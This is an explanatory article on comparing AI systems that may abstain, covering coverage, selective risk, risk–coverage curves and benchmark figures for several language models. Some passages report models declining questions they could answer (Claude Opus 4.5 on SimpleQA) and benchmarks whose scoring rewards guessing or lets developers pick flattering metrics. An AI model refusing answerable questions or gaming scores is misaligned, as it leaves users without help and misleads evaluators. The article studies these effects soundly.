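# Comparing AI systems at matched coverage: risk–coverage and severity-weighted loss–coverage curves

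## Systems that may decline to answer, and how they are measured

Some AI systems may decline to answer a question. A chatbot can reply "I don't know", and a machine that reads bank checks can set aside a smudged one for a clerk. Researchers call this abstention, or the reject option, and it is useful wherever a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. It also makes systems harder to compare, because a system that answers only easy questions will make few mistakes. Its error rate therefore depends on how many questions it declined as well as on the quality of its answers. Evaluators can address this by comparing errors at matched coverage, where each system answers the same share of the questions.

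*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys abstention in large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and defines it as the refusal to answer a query. It counts five kinds of reply as abstention: the model states that it cannot help, disputes the question, lays out several views without preferring one, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or declines for lack of knowledge. A model may also abstain partially, as in "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...". It may abstain because the question has no answer, because an answer might be harmful, or because it is unsure. Risk and coverage are mainly tools for the last case, where a correct answer exists but the system may not have it. Scorers still have to count each reply as correct, wrong or withheld, and a hedged guess could plausibly be counted as any of the three.

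### Three outcomes and three rates

Suppose a system is asked 100 questions. It answers 60, getting 45 right and 15 wrong, and declines to answer the other 40. Three rates describe the result.

| Rate | Definition | In the example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answers given ÷ all questions | 60 ÷ 100 = 60% | answer rate, percent answered |
| Selective risk, or risk | wrong answers ÷ answers given | 15 ÷ 60 = 25% | one minus precision |
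| Wrong-answer rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 15 ÷ 100 = 15% | generalized risk, hallucination rate |

In symbols, let N be the number of questions and A the set of questions that the system answers, and let eᵢ be 1 if the answer to question i is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, write coverage c and risk r as

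c = |A| / N  and  r = (1 / |A|) × Σ eᵢ, with the sum running over A.

The wrong-answer rate is then c × r, here 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. Risk is undefined for a system that answers nothing, because the denominator is zero.

The two error rates suit different people. Somebody who has just received an answer wants the risk, which is the chance that the answer is wrong, here one in four. An operator who pays for each mistake may care more about the 15 wrong answers per 100 requests. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this second quantity "generalized risk" and describes it as the risk of silent failure over all predictions, before the system decides which ones to reject. An "error rate" in a publication can be either, so the denominator is the first thing to check.

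### An answerer plus a rule for withholding

A typical selective system has two parts. An answerer f takes a question x and produces an answer f(x). A scorer s then attaches a number to that answer, the confidence score, and the system withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold τ. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, write the whole in this form:

output = f(x) if s(x, f(x)) ≥ τ, and no answer otherwise.

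Each threshold setting gives one operating point, a pair of coverage and risk. The system above operates at 60% coverage and 25% risk. If a higher threshold leaves only 40 answers, perhaps 6 of them wrong, the operating point moves to 40% coverage and 15% risk, and the wrong-answer rate falls to 6%. The 20 newly withheld answers include 9 wrong ones and 11 correct ones. Losing correct answers is the drawback of the reject option, and the size of the loss depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

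*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes IBM's machine for the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a wrong response costs the player money. The paper calls coverage "percent answered" and, instead of risk, uses precision, the share of given answers that are right. Its example is a machine that would get 40% right if it answered everything. If the machine's confidence score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it would reach "80 percent precision at 50 percent answered", since the 50 highest-scoring answers out of 100 would include all 40 correct ones. If the score carried no information, precision would stay at 40% at any threshold.

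### Where the confidence score comes from

The threshold rule uses only the order of the scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an image classifier's scores have to rank its answers coherently but need not be true probabilities. If answers scored 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, the scores can still be used to decide which answers to withhold, as long as answers scored 0.8 are right less often.

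For a language model, the confidence score that takes the least computation comes from its own token probabilities. The model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each. The score can be the average logarithm of those probabilities. One can also ask the model whether its answer is right. The score is then either the probability it assigns to the reply "true", a method called P(True), or a confidence level it states in words.

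Repeated sampling gives another signal. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that measures disagreement in meaning and ignores differences in wording. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the procedure, which is to sample several answers to one question, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the answers are across the groups. Ten samples with one meaning give an entropy of 0. Ten samples that split evenly between two meanings give ln 2, about 0.69, and so a lower confidence. Farquhar and colleagues aimed the method at arbitrary errors, which tend to change from one sample to the next. The score does not detect a mistake that the model repeats in all ten samples, because the entropy is then also 0.

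A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. These are the numbers the model's layers compute while producing an answer. Researchers train the probe on earlier answers that they have labelled correct or wrong.

These scores differ a good deal in how well they identify wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested several of them on nine pairings of a language model with a set of factual questions. Within each pairing, they withheld the same number of answers for every score and counted how many of those answers were wrong. Averaged across the pairings, 59% of the answers withheld using token probabilities were wrong, compared with 85% using semantic entropy. However, semantic entropy requires several generations per question, whereas a probe needs a batch of labelled answers once and adds little work after that.

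Some models are closed services that provide neither token probabilities nor activations, so Sarkar and colleagues use an external scorer. For image captions, this is a separate model that measures how well a picture and a caption match. The match score alone was fairly weak, and they improved it by using similar pictures and captions from a reference collection.

### From rejected characters to deep networks

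C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out a theory of the reject option in 1957 for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink, and returned to the subject at IBM in 1970. Agrawala (1977), *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints both papers. A badly printed character may resemble two numerals. Chow's machine computes the probability of each candidate and rejects the character if no candidate is probable enough, leaving it for a rescan or a human inspector. In the 1957 paper, Chow judges such machines by their error rate at a given rejection rate, which is a comparison at matched coverage. The designer can also put a weight on each kind of mistake and on rejection, since reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine.

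In 1970 Chow described performance by a curve of errors against rejections. Avoiding one error usually takes more than one rejection, because the machine also rejects characters that it would have read correctly. In one worked example, two equally common characters have signals that partly overlap. A machine that reads everything gets 12.5% wrong. If it rejects every signal in the overlap, it makes no errors, but it rejects 37.5% of the characters and loses two correct readings for each error avoided. Chow also proved that the best possible curve never gets steeper as rejections increase, so early rejections remove at least as many errors apiece as later ones. Both papers count errors over all characters, including the rejected ones. Chow's error rate is therefore the wrong-answer rate, and the rejection rate is one minus coverage.

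Chow assumed that the designer knows the probability distributions behind the data. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked what a system can achieve if it has to learn from examples. They named the risk–coverage trade-off and defined risk as the average loss on accepted cases only, so its denominator differs from Chow's. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, credit El-Yaniv with showing that Chow's expected cost, for a given cost of rejection, depends only on coverage and selective risk.

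The main results of El-Yaniv and Wiener concern learners that must make zero errors with certainty, in a setting without noise where one of the candidate rules is exactly right. A learner can do this by answering only where every rule that fits the training examples gives the same answer. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of cases where it must withhold an answer shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With infinitely many candidates, this is not guaranteed in general. Even with linear classifiers, which separate two classes by a flat boundary, for some data the learner must withhold every answer.

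Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective classification to deep neural networks. Their method scores each prediction by its softmax response, the largest of the class probabilities that the network outputs, and withholds predictions that score below a threshold. The user sets a tolerable risk, here an error rate, and an algorithm searches for a threshold that keeps the true risk below it with high probability while withholding as few predictions as possible. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their network misclassified about 6.5% of the images when it had to label them all. With the tolerable risk set at 1%, it labelled 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

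ImageNet, a much larger collection, was harder. There they guaranteed an error of 2%, with 99.9% probability, at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. The choice of score mattered here too. With only one guess allowed, the softmax response gave 10% error at 60% coverage. Another score, which measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are dropped at random, gave more than 20% at the same coverage.

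### Adjustable and fixed answer rates

In Geifman and El-Yaniv's design, the rule for withholding answers is separate from the model that produces them, so a user can adjust the threshold without changing the network. The same model can serve a clinic that accepts very few errors or a trivia app where many are acceptable. Some language models instead learn to abstain during training, for instance from a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, and each trained model has a single answer rate. Retraining with a different reward may barely change that rate. When Zhang and colleagues tried three rewards for abstention with one such method, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

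Human players also have natural answer rates. The Computing Community Consortium (2011) reported that Ken Jennings, a *Jeopardy!* champion, took 62% of the clues during a long winning streak and got 92% of those right. Ferrucci and colleagues thought that a machine would need to answer about 70% of the clues with more than 80% precision to compete at that level. We can't tell from these figures whether Jennings or such a machine would be right more often if both answered the same number of clues. Jennings's 62% also depended on buzzer speed as well as choice, because a player must beat the opponents to the buzzer before answering.

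Zhang and colleagues give a starker example with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Of all the questions asked, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. If the second model gave only its most confident 5% of answers, it might also be right 99% of the time. These figures don't settle which model is better, because each chose its own answer rate.

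## Why scores at self-chosen answer rates mislead

Each of the two imaginary models does better than the other on some metric that researchers use. Zhang and colleagues invented them because studies that train models to abstain typically report a single metric, and different studies choose different ones. The table shows four such metrics for the model that answers 5% of the questions and the model that answers 80%.

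| Score | Answers 5% | Answers 80% | An abstention counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct answers ÷ all questions) | 4.95% | 72% | a wrong answer |
| Wrong-answer rate | 0.05% | 8% | a correct answer |
| Accuracy minus wrong-answer rate | 4.9 | 64 | halfway between the two |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 99% | 90% | nothing, since the score leaves it out |

The 80% model does better on accuracy and on the difference, and the 5% model does better on the other two scores, so the developer of either model could pick a score that puts it ahead.

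### What an abstention is worth

A score that covers all the questions has to give an abstention some value relative to right and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual scores do this implicitly. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention v. A system with accuracy A and coverage c then scores

A + v × (1 − c).

When v is 0, the score equals accuracy, so declining a question scores the same as answering it wrong. When v is 1, the score equals one minus the wrong-answer rate, so declining scores the same as answering correctly. When v is ½, systems rank in the same order as they do by accuracy minus the wrong-answer rate, which some evaluators call the net score.

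The two imaginary models tie when v is about 0.89. Users who value an abstention more than that, nearly as much as a correct answer, will prefer the 5% model, and users who value it less will prefer the 80% model. Both preferences can be reasonable, but they reflect what the user needs and don't show which model is better at picking the questions to decline.

The same v determines when guessing raises a model's expected score. A model with a chance p of being right scores p on average by answering and v by declining, so it should answer whenever p is above v. When the score is accuracy, v is 0, so the model should always answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know somebody's birthday. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of getting a point, while "I don't know" is certain to get zero.

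Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove the general version for any test that marks answers only right or wrong and gives nothing for abstaining. Among ten influential benchmarks, they found that only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. It grades replies on a 10-point scale, and by their reading of its instructions, "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with some made-up facts gets 5 or 6.

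Under the net score, the break-even chance is 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider 50% arguably better than zero but not right for every question, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Test designers can set a different break-even chance by changing the penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses L points, the break-even chance is L ÷ (1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

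Accuracy on answered questions leaves out abstentions, so it doesn't require assigning them a value. Another answer raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is higher than the model's current accuracy. If a model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, one more answer with a 95% chance of being right would lower its expected score. A model can score very well by answering only a few easy questions, and the score alone doesn't show how many it declined.

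### Withholding answers at random

A model can improve some of these scores by discarding answers at random. Suppose the 80% model flips a coin before each answer and withholds the answer on tails. On average, it now answers 40% of the questions, and its wrong-answer rate falls from 8% to 4%, even though the coin flips are unrelated to which answers are wrong. Its accuracy also halves, from 72% to 36%, and its risk stays at 10%.

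The net score falls here, from 64 to 32, but for a weaker model it would rise. A model with 20 right answers and 70 wrong ones per 100 questions has a net score of −50. If it withholds half its answers at random, the score rises to about −25, and if it answers nothing, the score is 0. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models scored below zero when each wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points, even though the penalty was included in each question. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

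Risk is not comparable across answer rates, because a system with an informative confidence score can lower its risk just by raising the threshold for answering. Withholding answers at random, by contrast, leaves risk unchanged.

### AA-Omniscience and its three leaderboards

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall that penalizes wrong guesses, shows how far apart these scores can be for real models. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. At launch it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy.

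Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks models in three ways. Let C, W, P and U be the percentages of questions that a model answers correctly, wrongly, partially and not at all. Then

accuracy = C

net score = C − W

hallucination rate = W / (W + P + U).

The four percentages add up to 100, so the last denominator is 100 − C, the percentage of questions the model did not answer correctly. This metric differs from the "hallucination rate" of Zhang and colleagues, which divides wrong answers by all questions.

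In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its "Max" setting, has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67). But Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) describes LFM3-1.7B as a small model that fits in about 1 GB and that users can fine-tune for a specialized task.

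We can calculate Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate from its other two scores. It answers 79% of all questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means that it answers about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of the 21% it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, or about 57%, although rounding in the published scores means the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The 57% estimate is roughly seven times LFM3-1.7B's rate. But if we ignore partial answers, Fable 5.2 answers 91% of the questions and its risk is only about 13%.

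The high rate comes from the denominator, which counts only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Replacing an abstention with a correct answer shrinks the denominator and so makes the model's score worse. A model that gets 10 questions in 100 wrong and declines the other 90 has a hallucination rate of 10%. If it then learns the answers to 80 of the questions it declined, the 10 it still gets wrong are half of the 20 it fails to get right, and its hallucination rate rises to 50%.

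Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined, but the questions a model should have declined differ from model to model. A weak model's set includes many subjects of which it has no knowledge, while a strong model's may consist largely of questions on which it has partial or mistaken knowledge. OpenAI makes a related point with the example of a small model that has no knowledge of Māori and can simply decline to answer, whereas a model with some knowledge of the language has to work out how confident to be.

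Converting LFM3-1.7B's 8% into coverage and risk also requires its accuracy. Liquid AI reported an accuracy of about 9% on AA-Omniscience for a larger model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B. If LFM3-1.7B also answers 9 of every 100 questions correctly, it answers 8% of the other 91, or about 7, incorrectly. Its coverage would then be 16% and its risk about 45%. At an accuracy of 5%, its coverage would be 13% and its risk 60%.

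The comparison with Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Fable 5.2 could match LFM3-1.7B's coverage by withholding answers at random, and its risk would stay at about 13%. LFM3-1.7B would have a lower risk only if it got more than about a third of the questions right, which seems very unlikely for a model of its size. It answers at most 8% of questions wrongly, against about 12% for Fable 5.2, but mainly because it answers so few.

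On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. The next lowest was 12%. A program that declined every question would score 0%.

### What published totals can settle

Many publications give only a system's totals, without the confidence scores that would let a reader adjust its answer rate. The totals still limit what the system could achieve at a lower coverage. Suppose it answers a share A of all N questions correctly, and somebody withholds some of its answers until its coverage is c. It then gives cN answers. At most AN of these are correct, because withholding answers can't create new correct ones. At least (c − A)N are therefore wrong, and

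risk at coverage c ≥ (c − A) / c = 1 − A / c.

If c is smaller than A, the bound is zero, since all the remaining answers could be correct. A system reaches the bound only if its confidence score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, as in the Watson team's example. Most systems should fall between the bound and their previous risk.

The bound gives a quick check for comparing two systems. Suppose the more cautious system has coverage c and accuracy B, so its risk is 1 − B / c. If the other system has accuracy A, its risk at the same coverage can't be lower than 1 − A / c. So if B is larger than A, meaning the cautious system gets more questions right in total despite answering fewer, it has the lower risk at that coverage, however good the other system's confidence score is.

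The totals can also favor the system that answers more. If that system already has the lower risk, it can withhold answers at random until it matches the other system's coverage, and its risk will stay the same. It therefore still has the lower risk at that coverage unless its confidence score is worse than random. The totals don't determine which system ranks higher when the more cautious one has both lower risk and lower accuracy.

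#### An open case: two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI used it to compare gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined 52% of the questions, with the older o4-mini, which declined 1%. Kalai and colleagues later repeated the test, referring to gpt-5-thinking-mini as GPT-5-mini. They also ran a version that added an instruction to each question to make a best guess. All figures in the table are percentages, and coverage and risk are calculated from the published totals.

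| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 48 | 54 |
| OpenAI, o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99 | 76 |
| Repeat, GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 57 |
| Repeat, o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 97.4 | 79 |
| Told to guess, GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | 98.5 | 78 |
| Told to guess, o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | 99.6 | 80 |

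In OpenAI's own test, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 48% of the questions, and its risk is 54%. If o4-mini also answered only 48% and kept all its correct answers (24% of the questions), its risk would be (48 − 24) / 48 = 50%. It would be higher if o4-mini dropped any correct answers, so the totals don't show which model would have the lower risk at that coverage. In the repeat, the lower bound on o4-mini's risk at 36.8% coverage is 44%, well below GPT-5-mini's risk of 57%, so the order is unknown there too.

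My best reading of the first pair is still that the newer model would win.

To tie at 48% coverage, o4-mini would have to withhold 51 answers per 100 questions and lose only 2 correct ones, so 96% of the withheld answers would have to be wrong. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues with other models and questions, an average of 85% of the answers withheld using semantic entropy were wrong. At that rate, o4-mini's risk at 48% coverage would be about 66%.

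In the version with guessing, both models are at nearly full coverage, and GPT-5-mini is more accurate, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%. O4-mini's lead in accuracy at natural answer rates therefore came from guessing more often. The same figures show roughly how well GPT-5-mini chose which questions to decline. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions and gained about 6 percentage points of accuracy. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

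#### Settled cases: search tools and a newer model

In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tested a harness, software that lets a language model search and read scientific papers before it answers. They put 199 questions about the biology literature to OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, with and without the harness. On its own, the model had a coverage of 0.844 and a risk of 0.518. With the harness, coverage fell to 0.628 and risk to 0.104.

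The harness did more than make the model more cautious. The model alone gave 81 correct and 87 wrong answers, while with the harness it gave 112 correct and 13 wrong. If the model alone were cut to 125 answers to match the number given with the harness, at most 81 could be correct, so at least 44 would be wrong. That is a risk of at least 35%, compared with 10% with the harness.

In 25 cases, which count as unanswered, the model alone ended its turn without a final message. Even if all 25 had been correct, the total would be 106, still less than 112. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, 0.075 to 0.241, also excludes zero.

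The evidence is weaker for a version of the harness without internet access. It gave 96 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so the totals again favor the harness. But the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy, −0.010 to 0.161, includes zero, and the 25 missing messages could reverse the order.

Fischer and colleagues also tried simple retrieval, in which the model is given five documents and asked for an answer straight away. With this method, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 answered 25% of the questions at a risk of 50%. Without any documents, it answered 73% at a risk of 54%. Retrieval's risk was slightly lower, but the model alone gave 67 correct answers to retrieval's 25. If 50 of the model's unaided answers were picked at random, to match the number given with retrieval, about 23 would be correct on average. Picking them by even a weak confidence score might raise that above 25. The totals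 can't confirm this, because the bound at 25% coverage is zero.

With the full harness, Qwen3.6 answered 93.5% of questions, more than it did alone, at a risk of only 7%. It beats the model alone even without an adjustment for coverage.

Liquid AI reported that the AA-Omniscience net score rose from −78.42 for LFM2-8B-A1B to −24.70 for its successor, LFM2.5-8B-A1B. Accuracy rose only from 7.33% to 8.67%. Most of the gain came from abstention, which cut wrong answers from about 86 to 33 per 100 questions. If partial answers are ignored, the newer model has a coverage of 42% and a risk of 79%. If the older model answered only 42% of the questions, its risk would be at least 83%, even if it kept all its correct answers. The newer model is therefore ahead at that coverage, but the guaranteed improvement is much smaller than the 54-point rise in net score might suggest.

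### Three models at roughly equal coverage

Kalai and colleagues also published figures that allow a rough comparison of leading 2025 models at similar coverage, although they did not design their study to rank models. They tested four models on the SimpleQA questions, then added a consistency filter. Under the filter, a model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

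The paper reports accuracy and net score with and without the filter, on a test whose questions don't mention the scoring. Without the filter, GPT-5 has an accuracy of 0.49 and a net score of 0.05, so it answers 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44 of the questions wrongly. Its coverage is 0.49 + 0.44 = 0.93, and its risk is 0.44 / 0.93, or 47%. The table shows the same calculation for every model. The results are approximate because the inputs are rounded to two decimals.

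| Model | Natural coverage | Wrong-answer rate | Risk | Coverage with filter | Wrong-answer rate with filter | Risk with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 28% | 70% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 44% | 47% | 56% | 14% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 47% | 49% | 51% | 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 45% | 54% | 20% | 37% |

At natural answer rates, Claude Opus 4.5 gives far fewer wrong answers per question than GPT-5 or Grok 4 and has slightly lower risk. But it declines a third of the questions, while the other two decline few. When the filter brings all three to between 51% and 56% coverage, Opus 4.5 has the highest risk at 37%, compared with 29% for Grok 4 and 25% for GPT-5.

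The remaining differences in coverage don't explain this order. GPT-5 answers the most questions of the three and still has the lowest risk. Grok 4 answers slightly fewer than Opus 4.5 but gets more right in total, 36% against 34%, so Opus 4.5 would still have the higher risk if it withheld enough answers to match Grok 4's coverage. Rounding could move each risk by about a point, too little to change the order.

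Part of the explanation may be that Opus 4.5 declined many questions it could have answered. When the questions included an instruction to always guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while GPT-5's and Grok 4's barely changed, at 50% and 49%. If Opus 4.5 then answered every question, it got roughly a quarter of those it had previously declined right.

Kalai and colleagues caution that this was "not a controlled evaluation across models". They used default settings and did not equalize the cost of running each model. Newer models have since replaced all four. The calculation also covers only one filter on one set of short factual questions, and a different confidence score could change the ranking of the three models.

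## Building and reading a risk–coverage curve

Kalai and colleagues' consistency filter gave each model one extra operating point, at whatever coverage the filter left. If every answer has a confidence score, an evaluator can calculate the risk at every coverage and plot risk against coverage to get the risk–coverage curve.

### The procedure

1. Collect an answer and a confidence score for every question, including the questions that the system would normally decline.
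2. Grade all the answers, marking each error 1 and each correct answer 0.
3. Sort the answers by score, with the most confident first.
4. For each k from 1 to N, count the errors among the first k answers and divide by k. Plot the result against a coverage of k/N.

After sorting, let e₁ be the mark of the most confident answer, e₂ the mark of the next, and so on. The risk at coverage k/N is then

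R(k) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) calls this the prefix risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) gets the same curve by varying the score threshold. If no two answers share a score, a threshold equal to the k-th score accepts exactly the first k answers, so the two methods agree.

An image classifier computes a label before anyone applies a threshold, so an evaluator can easily recover the answers it withheld. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" gives no answer to grade, so the evaluator has to ask it for a best guess, as Kalai and colleagues did in one version of their SimpleQA test. Without those guesses, the curve stops at the share of questions the chatbot answered. N should still include the declined questions, because otherwise "100% coverage" would refer to a different set of questions for each system.

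The curve has no point at zero coverage, where the risk is 0 divided by 0. Gogulapati leaves it undefined, but others assign a value by convention. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets the accuracy there to 0, while *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) sets it to 1. The choice matters if somebody draws a line from the assigned point to the nearest measured one.

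### Ten questions, two systems

Suppose that two systems answer the same ten questions. Sorted from most to least confident, their marks are:

- System A: 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1
- System B: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0

| Coverage | A: errors so far | A: risk | B: errors so far | B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
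| 50% | 2 | 40% | 1 | 20% |
| 60% | 2 | 33% | 1 | 17% |
| 70% | 3 | 43% | 1 | 14% |
| 80% | 3 | 38% | 2 | 25% |
| 90% | 4 | 44% | 3 | 33% |
| 100% | 5 | 50% | 3 | 30% |

On these ten questions, B's risk is lower than A's at every coverage from 30% up and equal to it at 10% and 20%. A appears better at the systems' default settings because it answers only four questions, with a risk of 25%, while B answers nine, with a risk of 33%. If both answered four, A would make one error and B none, and if both answered nine, A would make four and B three.

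B's natural answer rate is also a poor choice for B. The one answer it withholds is correct, so its risk is higher at 90% coverage than at 100%.

### Reading points and slopes

The right end of the curve is the error rate with no abstention, here 50% for A and 30% for B. It depends only on the answers. The rest of the curve also depends on the confidence score, so two ways of scoring confidence in the same answers give curves that meet at the right end but usually differ elsewhere.

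One can read a curve upward from a chosen coverage to find the risk, or across from a tolerable risk to find the coverage. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) gives both readings for the model Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. At 80% coverage, the risk was 37% with a score based on average token probabilities and 27% with a score based on the model's check of its own answer. At a tolerable risk of 10%, the token-probability score allowed under 1% coverage and the self-check score allowed 46%. The difference between the scores looks much larger in the second reading, although both readings come from the same pair of curves.

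The slope shows how good the next answers are. If the risk is r₁ at coverage c₁ and r₂ at a higher coverage c₂, the answers added in between have an error rate of

(c₂r₂ − c₁r₁) / (c₂ − c₁).

Between 70% and 90% coverage, the error rate of the answers B adds is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.20, or 100%, because its eighth and ninth answers are both wrong. This rate is often much higher than the risk, which averages the added answers with all the more confident ones. An operator considering a lower threshold should therefore look at the error rate of the answers it would add. A risk of 25% at 80% coverage might sound acceptable even if most of the last answers accepted were wrong.

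The curve zigzags because each answer is either right or wrong. If the risk so far is R, a wrong answer in position k raises it by (1 − R)/k. A's first error is its third answer and raises the risk by 33 percentage points, while its last error is its tenth answer and raises it by fewer than 6. The left end of the curve is therefore the most jagged, and it also has the most sampling noise.

### The flat line and the floor

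If the score carries no information about which answers are wrong, using it to withhold answers is equivalent to withholding them at random. The curve is then flat, apart from noise, at the system's overall error rate. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), one method's accuracy stayed near 52% at all coverages, so abstaining would have given its users fewer answers without improving accuracy.

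A score can also be informative about something other than whether the final answer is right. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele et al., 2026) studies software that identifies a molecule from its mass spectrum. The software predicts which chemical substructures the molecule contains, then ranks a list of candidates by how well they match. When risk was measured by whether the top candidate was right, scores based on uncertainty about the substructures gave nearly flat curves. Scores based on uncertainty about the ranking did much better. A confident prediction of the substructures doesn't help much when several candidates share them, and an uncertain one may be enough when the right candidate is unlike the rest.

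The lowest possible curve for a given set of answers comes from placing every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. If C of the N answers are correct, the risk on this perfect-ordering curve is

max(0, 1 − C/k).

This is the bound used earlier to compare systems from their published totals, plotted here at every coverage level. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) gives the example of a classifier with a 29% error rate. Its lowest possible risk is zero up to 71% coverage, then rises to 29% at full coverage.

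System A's floor is zero up to 50% coverage, and B's is zero up to 70%. A is on its floor from 80% coverage up because its first eight answers include all five correct ones. At 80% coverage, B's risk is 25%, which is above its floor of 12.5% but still lower than A's. Distance from the floor measures how well a system sorts its answers, and a system with worse answers can be better at sorting them.

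*Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (Lee, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which a group of models that fill in missing facts in a database got only about 11% of the answers right on one dataset. At 85% coverage their risk was 88.2%, only 0.6 points above the floor of 87.6% that a perfect confidence score would have reached. The high risk therefore came almost entirely from the models' low accuracy and doesn't show that the confidence score failed.

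The floor is also a useful check on published figures. An earlier version of Lee's paper reported an accuracy of 62.3% on all questions and 78.4% at 85% coverage. If both figures describe the same predictions, accuracy at 85% coverage can't exceed 0.623 / 0.85, or 73.3%. Lee now recommends withholding the paper's old headline claim until someone explains the discrepancy.

In practice, few scores could reach the floor, because doing so requires knowing which answers turned out to be wrong. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that, without hindsight, the lowest risk at any coverage comes from sorting answers by their probability of being wrong. If every answer had the same 30% chance of being wrong, the best achievable curve would be flat at 30%, although the floor would be zero up to about 70% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot call the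 distance to the floor the selective-classification gap. They trace it to several causes besides poor sorting, including inherently ambiguous questions and models too weak to learn the task, so a large gap does not prove that a better confidence score exists.

### Curves that rise and curves that cross

Risk can rise as a system becomes more selective, contrary to expectation, if some of its most confident answers are wrong. System A's risk rises from 25% to 33% when its coverage drops from 40% to 30%, because its third most confident answer is an error.

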